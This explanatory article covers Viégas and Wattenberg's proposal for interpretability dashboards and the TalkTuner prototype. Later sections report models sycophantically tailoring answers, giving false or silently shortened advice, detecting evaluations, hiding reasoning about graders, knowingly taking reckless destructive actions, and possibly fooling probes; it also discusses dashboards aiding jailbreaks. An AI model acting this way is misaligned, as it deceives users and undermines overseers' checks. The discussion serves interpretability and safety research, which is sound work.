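# Viégas and Wattenberg's human-centered case for interpretability and model transparency

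## Why Viégas and Wattenberg want users to see inside AI models

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, computer scientists at Harvard and Google, argue that the people who use an AI system should be able to see and adjust part of its internal state. Their argument belongs to interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of a trained AI model produce its output. Most interpretability research serves specialists, but Viégas and Wattenberg would also like to put some of its results on a dashboard, a display beside the chat that shows selected parts of the model's internal state in real time, sometimes with controls.

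Viégas and Wattenberg came to AI from data visualization for the general public. Wattenberg has a doctorate in mathematics, and Viégas has one from the MIT Media Lab. According to Wattenberg's Berkman Klein Center profile, *Martin Wattenberg*, they led the IBM laboratory that built Many Eyes, a public visualization platform, and then founded a studio before joining Google. Their 2012 Wind Map, an animated map of wind over the United States, is in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. At Google they co-founded the People + AI Research group (PAIR), and at Harvard they lead the Insight + Interaction Lab. Another of their projects, Web Seer, compares Google's suggested endings for "why doesn't he" and "why doesn't she". Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reports that "ask me out" is among the most popular endings for "why doesn't he", and "leave" is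 among the most popular for "why doesn't she".

### End users before ChatGPT

In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Viégas was already making the case for end users in a talk at her old laboratory, the MIT Media Lab. *Empowering End-Users through AI Transparency and Interpretability* (2021) covered techniques "aimed at end-users, instead of ML [machine learning] experts". She hoped these techniques would give people control of AI systems and help them develop calibrated trust, meaning they would trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it is not.

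In *AI Dashboard Design*, an invited talk in December 2024, Viégas said that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users as well as experts have access to it.

In 2021 Viégas probably had in mind something close to a tool for pathologists that she and Wattenberg had described in a joint keynote the year before. Pathologists look at a slide of tissue and search for past cases that resemble it. The Google team gave them sliders labeled with medical concepts, so that they could ask for similar cases with more stroma (supporting tissue) or fewer fused glands. Twelve pathologists compared this tool with a conventional system that returned only a prediction and a confidence level. All twelve preferred the tool with sliders, and they trusted it significantly more. But the speakers didn't report whether trust rose where the tool was right and fell where it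 was wrong, so the result doesn't show that the trust was calibrated. The doctors could also judge the results by eye, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't.

### Activations, probes and steering

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer after layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. If one layer produces 5,000 activations, a researcher can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. The sliders worked because directions in such spaces sometimes have a meaning that people recognize. For example, in early work that mapped words to points, the step from Rome to Italy was roughly the same as the step from Paris to France.

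Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image-recognition network registers stripes. The method that Wattenberg and Viégas described begins with a set of striped pictures (ties and shirts will do, with no zebras) and a set of random ones. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Such a classifier, which reads one property from activations, is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum,

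s = w · a + b,

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights learned from the examples, and *b* a constant. A high *s* means stripes. The weights also pick out a direction in the space, along which inputs become more stripe-like. Swap the pictures for conversations with rich and poor users and the same procedure yields a probe for wealth.

Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. The researcher replaces the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets its strength. The vector can come from a probe. Steering can also test whether the model uses what the probe detects, because a probe may pick up information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the output. If adding the vector changes the answers in the expected way, that is evidence that the network uses that direction. Mechanistic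 interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the internal features and computations behind a model's behavior, studies such causal questions.

### The Portuguese conversation

Early in 2023 Viégas, who is Brazilian, tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by greeting it and asking how its day had been. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing, and ChatGPT used the masculine. When she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal dinner, it recommended a suit, as Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box*. When she said she was thinking of wearing a dress, ChatGPT endorsed the idea and addressed her in the feminine, without mentioning the change. Viégas recalled her reaction in a talk that The Harvard Crimson (2023) covered that November: "Was there an internal model of the user's gender or not?"

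The episode can't settle that question. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) acknowledge in *The System Model and the User Model*, the essay that grew out of it, that the switch is hardly surprising. Any program that had learned enough statistics about which words occur together would write feminine forms after "dress", even if nothing inside it represented the user. But the conversation did make an assumption visible. English has no gendered "you", so an English speaker could have had the same exchange and noticed nothing. To see the effect in English, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest telling the chatbot your name and then asking it to write about you in the third person.

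### Gauges

That summer Viégas visited the National Railway Museum in York and found the analogy that the pair have used ever since. The earliest locomotives had controls for going forward and stopping, but no gauges for steam pressure or water level. Boilers exploded and people died, but builders kept making more powerful engines because the engines were useful. Later models had both gauges. Eventually railways coupled a dynamometer car behind the locomotive, where staff recorded speed, pulling force, and coal and water use. According to Harvard Magazine, Viégas told her audience that the history "gave me a lot of hope".

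Viégas's railway analogy supports dashboards for ordinary people only if someone typing to a chatbot is more like a train's driver than a passenger. The dynamometer car carried engineers, and the gauges in the cab were for the crew. Passengers had neither and came to little harm without them. The pair's household examples fit ordinary users better, since people can use an oven without engineering training. In the announcement of a 2024 talk, Harvard VPAL's *From Victorian Trains to Chatbots* (2024), they argue that if toasters and coffeemakers display their internal state, people should expect no less from machine learning systems.

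Deciding what to measure is harder. Steam pressure has a unit, and engineers could learn what level would burst a boiler. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, and Viégas and Wattenberg try to supply one in their essay.

### The world model hypothesis

"The System Model and the User Model" starts with gauges and then turns to a Tesla's touchscreen, which draws the cars and lanes that the vehicle's software has detected. Tesla's engineers designed that model of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that neural networks develop comparable models by themselves during training, and that researchers can find them. Their "world model hypothesis" is that important behavior of a network can be tied to interpretable internal models of parts of its world. If the hypothesis holds, some of those models should be worth showing to users, and choosing them is a job for interface designers as much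 as interpretability researchers.

They believe it mainly because people who look for interpretable representations often find them. Researchers had found single neurons in vision networks that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears, and had used probes to recover grammatical structure from language models. The pair's own lab had worked with a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network was given neither the rules nor any information that there was a board, but its activations still contained a representation of the board.

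This kind of evidence warrants a little caution, since researchers seldom publish their failed searches, and several of the cleanest cases come from small networks with artificial tasks. Viégas and Wattenberg call their own hypothesis controversial and the opposing view plausible too. That view, which they trace to Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, is that a language model is a "haphazard" collection of statistics about text. If so, nothing inside the model would correspond to the user, and a dashboard gauge for "age" would not measure anything in particular.

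Viégas and Wattenberg therefore put less weight on the hypothesis than its name suggests. A network may well combine some interpretable models with a mass of inscrutable memorized statistics, and that would be enough for their purposes. It could even be enough for some functions of the activations to have a general effect on behavior. In a later version of the argument, *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a limited number of important dimensions may provide a useful amount of transparency. A fuel gauge is useful without a full account of the engine. This weaker premise is much easier to defend, but a few readable dimensions may leave out whatever is driving a particular answer, and the user has no way of telling when that has happened.

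Their lab later ran a small test related to the dispute. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, slides from an October 2024 colloquium, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) ask whether a probe for the user's wealth reads a "world model" or merely a "word model". The probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car" as wealthy, but it may only be registering an expensive word. So the researchers tried car brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce in two sentences. The user's predicted wealth rose with the price of the brand in "I have a … car" but hardly changed in "George told me his friend has a … car".

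That counts against the simplest word-association explanation. It may not rule out subtler ones, since the sentence about George puts more words between the speaker and the car. Viégas described another variant in her November 2023 talk, which survives in a machine transcript, *Lecture Notes*. When the user said "my dad has a … car", the user's predicted wealth also rose, but less steeply. A sensible person would infer the same about the child of a Rolls-Royce owner.

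The lab also tried steering. A student asked Meta's Llama 2 how to get from Boston to Hawaii for a vacation. With the wealth direction at a middle setting, the answer mentioned direct and connecting flights. When the student pushed the activations toward "lower", the answer was that unfortunately there were no direct flights. At the other end, Viégas said, the answer included private jets and helicopters. This is one question to one model, but it's the right kind of evidence because only the model's internal state changed.

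### The User Model and the System Model

Any sizable network would have far more internal state than a screen could show, so Viégas and Wattenberg pick out two parts that they expect to matter in almost every use. One is the User Model, which is the AI system's internal representation of the person using it, accurate or not. It might include the person's age, gender or location. They point out that a 53-year-old Londoner asking about clothes would like to know if the advice is meant for a teenager in Cleveland. The User Model might also include something like a judgment of the person. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user, "You have not been a good user", and Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that some internal state lay behind the remark.

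In the same conversation, the chatbot went on to say, "I have been a good Bing." Viégas and Wattenberg use this line to introduce the System Model, which is what an AI system internally represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. The term does not imply consciousness, and they avoided "self-model" because it might. They single out the system and the user because, as they observe in the 2025 article, an interface can't exist without both. People in particular trades would want to see more. For example, a programmer might like to see which coding style the system has registered, and a composer might like to see which genre.

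Viégas and Wattenberg want the dashboard to run alongside the conversation, not replace it. They take seriously the objection that users could just ask a chatbot about itself, and they allow that the right questions might reveal something useful. But they point out that people watch each other's faces and notice drumming fingers, even though human speech is so expressive. They add that there may be information about its internals that an AI system "cannot or will not express". The Portuguese conversation is a mild example, since the chatbot didn't comment on the switch of gender. Some of the most important information may also be very simple, such as whether the system's stance toward the user is positive or negative, and a light will convey that faster than a paragraph.

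### Trust, hidden tailoring and control

Viégas and Wattenberg tend to present the benefits of a dashboard together. There are really three claims in there, and they could come apart.

One is that a display helps people calibrate their trust. The pair's favorite case is an indicator of whether the system is in a factual or a fictional mode. Viégas wants a warning light for the moment of change, one that amounts to "I just flipped from fact to fiction", as Harvard Magazine quotes her. For this to work, the reading has to track reliability, and people have to respond to it by trusting the right answers more and the wrong ones less. A factual mode is no guarantee of a correct fact. (The pair think that even a shaky reading is worth showing, because the shakiness is itself informative.)

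Viégas and Wattenberg also argue that a display exposes tailoring and bias that users would otherwise miss. Viégas cites a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When a user introduced himself as a conservative from Texas, one of Anthropic's models answered that it would choose a smaller government. It gave the opposite answer to a liberal woman from San Francisco. Viégas got a similar result when she asked ChatGPT whether the United States should regulate AI. It gave an MBA student who believed in free markets a balanced survey of viewpoints, but answered a worker at a watchdog nonprofit that experts broadly agreed on the need for some regulation. Wattenberg told Weaver that this can be "an effective way of tailoring answers, but also a problematic way".

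A dashboard exposes such tailoring only if it displays an attribute that affects the answer. Even then, a user who reads "politically conservative" on the screen learns how the system has classified them, but can't see the answer a liberal would have received unless they can change the setting and ask again.

Viégas and Wattenberg also claim that users can correct the system when it has them wrong. *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), their March 2025 Berkman Klein Center talk at Harvard, promised that end users could both see and control how a chatbot perceives them. Control is the most technically demanding part, because the direction must have a causal effect on the output, and moving along it must change the labeled attribute without changing others. Users also have to know which setting serves them. Viégas can easily correct "male," but it's less clear what someone should do if a correct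 reading of "low income" brings worse travel advice, since the remedy would be to enter a falsehood about themselves.

### Their own cautions

Viégas and Wattenberg warn that useful information can still be unwelcome. A user's gender is relevant to clothing advice, but automated gender inference has a troubled record. A coding assistant might accurately estimate a programmer's skill, and seeing that estimate would reassure some people and insult others. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest borrowing an old test for speech: is it true, necessary and kind? They expect that only extensive experiments and real-world experience will show which features help.

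Viégas and Wattenberg also oppose cartoons. A little face showing the system's "mood" would imply far more than the data support. A drawing of the user would be worse, because it would have to give the person an age, a build and clothes that no probe had measured. They prefer plain dials and lights, which also remind people that they are dealing with a machine. The mock-up in their essay follows this advice. It has a panel of simple readings to the left of the chat, several of them deliberately provocative, and highlights in orange any that has just changed sharply.

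### From a tentative essay to standards

In 2023 the pair called their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a User Model or a System Model in any large system. They dropped that disclaimer two years later, when they revised the essay for The Bridge, a magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. By then they could cite others' research on steering, displays from the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, and TalkTuner, a working prototype from their own lab. They also made some claims more confidently. For example, they changed "would speculate" to "appears to" in their claim that ChatGPT has a model of the user's gender in every language. But they slightly weakened their expectation that the User Model and System Model would be "universally important", changing the phrase to "generally important". They still describe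 the question of which internal states help users, and when, as wide open.

The larger change is that Viégas and Wattenberg treat dashboards in the article as a step toward control, whereas the essay is mostly about monitoring. They compare these instruments with the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft safer and easier to handle in the early twentieth century. In the essay they had already imagined an alert for when a system was unsure whether it was talking to an adult or a child. In the article they single out children and say that dashboards with steering may be especially important for keeping vulnerable users safe. They don't say whether a parent, a school or the child would hold the controls.

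Viégas and Wattenberg also propose that if some readings of a model's internals prove valuable across many AI systems, they could become the basis of standards, and society could debate acceptable limits. They compare this to speedometers and speed limits, each of which would be of little use without the other. They think people can hardly form an opinion on what the limits should be without any view of the internals. The idea is attractive, but unlike a car's speed, a probe's score depends on the model, the layer and the examples used to build the probe. A legal limit on, say, inferred hostility toward the user would first need a measurement that means the same thing in two companies' products.

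Companies might also prefer to keep such readings to themselves. When someone raised this after her November 2023 talk, Viégas answered that regulation was one way to address it, and that developers should want dashboards for their own engineers before a product reaches the public. The second reason is a good argument for dashboards inside the company, but it does less to explain why the company would share them. Weaver reports that at a 2025 workshop where the pair showed their prototype, proposals included giving users access to the traits a system infers about them and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. *Inside the Black Box*, a February 2026 notice from the Berkman Klein Center, promotes Weaver's feature again with a remark by Wattenberg that people should treat an AI system as something with a point of view, and shows no change in the pair's position.

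## How their aims differ from safety-focused interpretability

Safety-focused interpretability begins with a different worry, that a capable model may have aims it doesn't reveal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay for a general audience, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that AI systems are grown more than built, so training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testers can look for this tendency by talking to the model, but if the model is deceptive, its answers are poor evidence. Amodei compares this to "trying to determine if someone is a terrorist by asking them".

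He would like experts to have something closer to a brain scan, with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems before release. Anthropic has tested the idea in an exercise where one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a flaw, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

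Experts also have reason to keep checking a model once it is in use. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioral audits, internal signs suggested the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. It occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, and none of this appeared in its written reasoning. A 24-hour check before Anthropic's staff began using the model had missed the most concerning behaviors.

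In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them.

The remaining worry is that a partial view will miss the dangerous part. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" asks Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). It is unclear whether an expert would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features, meaning combinations of neurons that match a recognizable concept, in one medium-sized commercial model, and it believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, searching all 30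 million features would cover about 3% of the model's concepts at most.

One commenter on Nanda's article suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounts for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covers.

Nanda doubts that inspecting models will ever achieve what Amodei hopes for. He agrees that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear. He used to think interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now expects neither internal nor external methods to be that reliable against a superintelligent system, and would combine them.

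### Shared tools and shared people

Viégas and Wattenberg have ties to safety-focused interpretability researchers. Wattenberg co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organizations. The survey supports dashboards for end users and cites the pair's essay, though its views aren't necessarily those of every author. Amodei thanks Wattenberg for feedback on drafts. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did much to create mechanistic interpretability, commented on drafts of the pair's essay. Viégas and Wattenberg credit him and Chris Hamblin with stressing that a dashboard should highlight changes, as the orange marking in their mock-up does.

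Viégas and Wattenberg also use the same methods as safety-focused researchers. They co-wrote the 2022 study that found a representation of the Othello board inside a neural network, and *Inference-Time Intervention*, which steered a language model toward truthful answers. TalkTuner's controls build on that steering work. The TalkTuner paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and from two effective altruism organizations. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a program for research on controlling superhuman AI, supported one of the paper's researchers.

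Viégas and Wattenberg share some aims with safety researchers. In their essay, they ask whether the System Model has readable elements related to deception, and suggest that the interface should give users a "heads-up" when a chatbot is behaving badly. Anthropic's experts look for similar things. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

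### Who needs to read the model

Viégas and Wattenberg themselves draw a mild contrast between their aims and those of safety-focused interpretability. Viégas holds that interpretability can succeed only if lay people have access to it. The TalkTuner paper, which she and Wattenberg co-wrote, also asks for that access, "in addition to empowering experts". Chen and colleagues add that existing tools for finding bias demand too much time and expertise for most people.

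There is good reason to make a model's workings visible to both users and auditors. Users know their own age and what they meant to ask, so they can spot a mistaken inference that an auditor would have no way to recognize. But they see only their own conversations, and will probably miss a behavior that appears once in a million chats. Experts might still be able to make a model safer without the public's help. If so, public access would need a different justification, such as people's interest in knowing how a machine has classified them.

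Researchers could test this by adapting Anthropic's exercise with the planted flaw. They could plant a bias in one model and a hidden aim in another, then give both to experts, to ordinary users with a dashboard and to ordinary users without one. If the dashboard users caught problems that the experts missed, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition would look much stronger. TalkTuner's participants noticed biases that its designers hadn't expected, but nobody gave experts the same task for comparison.

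### How much of the model they need to understand

Viégas and Wattenberg would settle for a few readable dimensions, but they don't explicitly contrast this with what a safety audit would require. The standards differ because one good reading can tell a user whether a chatbot represents them as a teenager, while an expert checking whether anything in the model would harm people has to rule out things that nobody has thought of.

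Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction within safety work. Monitoring a model can be useful with only a partial description of it, while "enumerative safety", which means checking a model's features to confirm that none is dangerous, would require a far more complete description. Under this distinction, a dashboard is a kind of monitoring.

Many safety researchers now also accept partial views of a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda announced his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behavior, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to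 a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop it from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behavior again without needing a full account of the model.

Nanda's team also found that linear probes and steering vectors work better than sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method for extracting features, when researchers already know which concept they want. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". That is encouraging for dashboards, since each dial is built for a concept chosen in advance. But Nanda found sparse autoencoders better for generating unexpected hypotheses, and it is likely that nobody will have built a dial for a hidden aim. A team could measure how serious that gap is by fixing the set of dials, having outsiders train various hidden aims into copies of the model, and counting how often any dial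 moves.

### Who may change its state

Amodei imagines experts making the changes. His example is Golden Gate Claude, a model in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The public could enjoy the result, but Anthropic chose the setting. Viégas and Wattenberg would give users some of the controls. Neither side presents this as a disagreement, and it may be a minor one as long as the controls cover only things like the user's age or gender.

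Even those controls aren't always harmless. If a chatbot is more careful with children, a child who can set the age reading to "adult" can switch off that safeguard. Steering may also have side effects, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents each user attribute independently. A trial of each control could measure unwanted changes, including whether the model became less accurate or more willing to help with something dangerous. If only some controls pass, a company could reasonably offer those to everyone and keep the rest for its engineers.

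### Whether its internals are alien

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, for the view that AI systems will develop "incredibly alien" inner workings, and said that the Othello study and similar work "suggest the opposite". The 2025 version omits that sentence. Sharkey and colleagues, including Wattenberg, still mention "potentially alien cognition".

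Amodei's history of the field contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic's researchers found that most single neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders then recovered features that people could understand, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". But researchers can only label what they recognize, so a growing list of readable features doesn't show how much of the model remains unreadable. A better test would be to rebuild a model's behavior from its readable features alone and measure how much of its ability remains. If that share fell as models became more capable, the result would support Yudkowsky's view. The User Model might do fairly well on this test because age and income are already human categories, but the System Model seems more likely to do poorly.

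### Misuse and models that fool their readers

Viégas and Wattenberg anticipate the objection that a malicious user could watch the dials to steer a chatbot toward a harmful answer. They concede this may be true, but think the positives "would outweigh the negatives". They compare the dials to a speedometer, which may tempt people to see how fast the car can go but is worth having for safety in general.

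The speedometer comparison somewhat understates the risk, because a readout could make an attack more efficient, whereas a speedometer doesn't make a car faster. According to Amodei, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) can only be found by trial. An attacker who sees only refusals learns little from each failure. With a dial showing, say, the model's suspicion of the user, they could keep whichever wording lowered it and build from there. However many users are honest, one successful attacker could do a great deal of damage.

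How much a dashboard helps attackers depends heavily on which readings it shows. A reading of the user's age would help them little, but the warnings most valuable for safety are probably also the most useful for an attack. A dashboard adds less risk when anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers can already inspect the internals. Security testers could measure the added risk by attacking the same model with and without each reading, but the benefit to honest users would have to be measured separately.

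Their other reply concerns a model that is itself trying to harm people. They say a readout then provides "information asymmetry," meaning that the human sees something about the model's internal state that the model may not be able to use easily. The Mythos Preview findings support this, since Anthropic's experts could read signs of concealment that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

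But this advantage could be lost. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that a system might learn to fool the instrument, or trick a person into describing the reading. They suggest that social norms could help, such as one against telling a robot its own emotions. That might work among a handful of auditors, but ordinary users would break the norm constantly, because the obvious response to a surprising reading is to ask the chatbot about it.

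Training is a greater danger. Amodei says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability outputs, because the readings are valuable as an independent check. He compares them to a hidden test set, which is no longer a fair test once a model has trained on it. A public dashboard could accidentally bring the readings into training. Suppose users give a thumbs-down whenever the deception light comes on, and the company trains the next model on those ratings. The training would reward whatever keeps the light off, whether that is honesty or a form of deception the probe can't detect. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping some readings private and excluding dashboard conversations from training. They could then check after each round of training whether the public readings still agreed with the private ones.

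### Agents that nobody is watching

Both the essay and the article are about dialogue, in which a person reads each reply and can glance at a panel beside it. An agent may write code and move files for hours before anyone looks, and a warning on a panel is no use if nobody is there to see it. Users would want to know about Mythos 5's reckless actions in pursuit of their own goals, but they may no longer be watching when those actions happen.

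A live display isn't enough for this, but the readings could be. In the 2023 essay, though not in the 2025 version, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that companies let outside software receive data on a model's internal state, perhaps as a stream running parallel to the text. They were thinking of chatbots in Slack or on voice devices, but the idea also suits agents well, because a program could use the same stream to pause an agent and call someone when a reading crossed a threshold.

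False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps overnight, all of them harmless, and the probe wrongly flags 1%. The user wakes to 20 alarms, or to an agent that stopped 20 times. Most people would soon raise the threshold, which would let more bad actions through. A more careful check on each flagged step would help, but it would be slower.

When an agent takes its instructions from another program, it's unclear whom the User Model would describe. It would be more useful to measure whether the agent represents its next action as forbidden, which safety experts are already working on. Lay users could still choose what sets off an alarm and pauses an agent on their own computer, and read a log in the morning. To test whether this helps, researchers could leave agents running overnight with opportunities to do damage, give some owners the alarms and the log and others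 only the agent's own report, and compare how many harmful actions each group stopped or discovered.

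## TalkTuner: a chatbot that shows and lets users change its picture of them

TalkTuner was the first working test of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal. In 2024 Chen and colleagues, working in the pair's Harvard lab, added a dashboard to a chatbot. It showed users four parts of the chatbot's User Model, which were its representations of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also override these representations and ask for a new answer. The prototype therefore gave some evidence on all three of the pair's claims, about trust, hidden tailoring and control.

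The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2023. Anyone could download it, so the lab could access its activations, which OpenAI doesn't allow with ChatGPT. The model is weak by the standards of late 2026, and TalkTuner is outdated as a system. Researchers have since built other ways to do the same job. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, describes a single compact representation of the user that researchers can read and write back into the model.

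### Invented users

A probe learns from labeled examples, but the lab had no real chats labeled with each user's age, schooling and income. So Chen and colleagues asked language models to write as particular kinds of users, such as an older adult or someone with little schooling, and used those descriptions as the labels. This gave them 13,900 conversations. The labels covered four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status.

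Gender originally had a third category, non-binary. According to Yida Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the team removed it because of numerous problems in the generated conversations and the resulting probes, including a tendency to confuse non-binary identity with sexual orientation. As a result, TalkTuner cannot correctly describe a non-binary user's gender. The team caught this stereotype because it was crude, but in the categories that remain, a language model playing a woman or a poor person may rely on subtler stereotypes that nobody would notice by reading the chats.

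It's less clear how much that matters. If the chatbot's own picture of older people is stereotyped, a probe trained on stereotypes might detect it rather well. Problems arise when real people don't talk like the stereotype. The Berkman Klein Center reports that participants at the 2025 workshop where the pair showed TalkTuner thought some probes seemed to reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that they wanted future studies to use real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

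### Reading the User Model

To get a reading, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, as if the chatbot were about to give its opinion: "I think the [attribute] of this user is". They recorded the activations at the last word and trained a linear probe on them for each category. The probe computes

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩),

where *x* is the list of activations at one layer and θ is the list of weights that the probe has learned. The angle brackets stand for the usual weighted sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the dashboard can show as a percentage.

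The researchers tested the reading probes on conversations they had held back from training. Accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the attribute, while random guessing would get 0.25 for age and 0.50 for gender.

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the role-players were writing to reveal who they were. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier given only the words of the same conversations, without access to activations, scores 0.92 to 0.98. For example, someone playing a child mentions homework, which makes their age easy to infer from the text.

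The unfinished sentence also makes the probe's readings harder to interpret, because it pushes the model toward inferring something about the user at that moment, and the probe reads the result. A clear reading therefore doesn't show that the model was already using the person's age when it wrote its last answer, and steering is the better test of that.

### Steering it

Suppose a layer had only two activations, instead of the real model's 5,120. If the probe for "upper class" has the weights θ = (2, −1) and the activations at some point in a chat are *x* = (0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the dashboard shows 50%.

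The length of θ is √5, so moving the activations 2 units in the direction of θ adds 2√5, or about 4.47, to the weighted sum. The reading rises to σ(4.47), or about 99%.

A push along a probe's own direction always raises that probe's score, so that jump isn't evidence that the chatbot will treat the user as rich. Conversely, a push in the direction (1, 2), which is at right angles to θ, adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the reading would stay at 50% even if the chatbot began treating the user as rich.

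This issue affects TalkTuner because it reads and steers with different vectors. Chen and colleagues found that the probes that read an attribute most accurately weren't the most effective at changing the chatbot's behavior, so they trained a second set, the control probes, for steering. They trained these on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot replies, without the added sentence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found the same split in three newer models, for other concepts.

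When someone changes a setting on the dashboard, TalkTuner replaces the activations *x* with

x + N·v,

where *v* is the vector from the control probe and *N* sets the strength of the push. The researchers used N = 8 and applied the change in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40. The words of the conversation stay exactly as they were.

To test the controls, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute, with answers that might reasonably depend on that attribute. They steered the model, collected its answers and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers had changed as intended. Steering with the control probes succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the reading probes.

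The lower figure is arguably more important for the dashboard, because the dashboard displays readings from the reading probes. If steering with those probes' vectors had done nothing, the dashboard might have been showing information that the chatbot never used. Steering with them changed the answers most of the time, so the displayed attributes seem to be connected to the chatbot's behavior, though more loosely than the best steering vectors are.

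Using GPT-4 as the judge is convenient, but the test isn't very demanding. An answer for an "older adult" that mentions arthritis and gentle walks is easy to recognize, so a high success rate probably partly reflects how stereotyped the steered answers were. The test also couldn't detect whether steering on age had changed the treatment of gender, or whether the new answer was still correct.

The question about getting from Boston to Hawaii shows why correctness matters. Viégas and Wattenberg's slides include more of the reply at the low setting. The chatbot opens with "Hey there!", says there are no direct flights, and suggests layovers in Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle. A nonstop flight did exist at the time. Suggesting a cheaper option would have been tailoring, which many people on a tight budget would welcome, but the chatbot told this user something false.

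Chen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the user asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When the user's socioeconomic status was low, the chatbot planned only eight days and didn't say it had shortened the trip.

Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so either example could be partly due to chance. In a result on Chen's project page, the model recommended steadily more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers pushed its picture of the user further toward "upper class". This is stronger evidence because random variation wouldn't produce such a steady rise.

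### The dashboard

TalkTuner's panel sits to the left of the chat. For each attribute it shows the categories and a percentage that the project page calls a confidence score, and it updates them after every turn. A control beside each category lets the user push the chatbot's representation toward it, then regenerate the last answer and compare the two. In the team's demonstration, someone switches on "male" and the chatbot recommends more masculine clothes. (The Berkman Klein Center's account adds race to the attributes, but the paper has only the four.)

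The percentages are probably the weakest part of the design. They are scores from probes trained on role-players who kept hinting at the traits they were playing, but they look like the chance that the reading is right. For a real person who reveals much less, a reading of 95% might well be right far less than 95% of the time. People are used to car gauges that were checked against a physical quantity, and TalkTuner's panel has no warning that its percentages are a different kind of measurement.

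### Nineteen real users

Chen and colleagues then ran a study with 19 participants, most of them highly educated. Each person used three versions of the chatbot: an ordinary version, one that displayed the readings, and one that also had controls. The three tasks were getting advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip, and designing an exercise program.

After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time on average. Accuracy improved as each chat went on, presumably because people revealed more about themselves. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a User Model or that it was so accurate.

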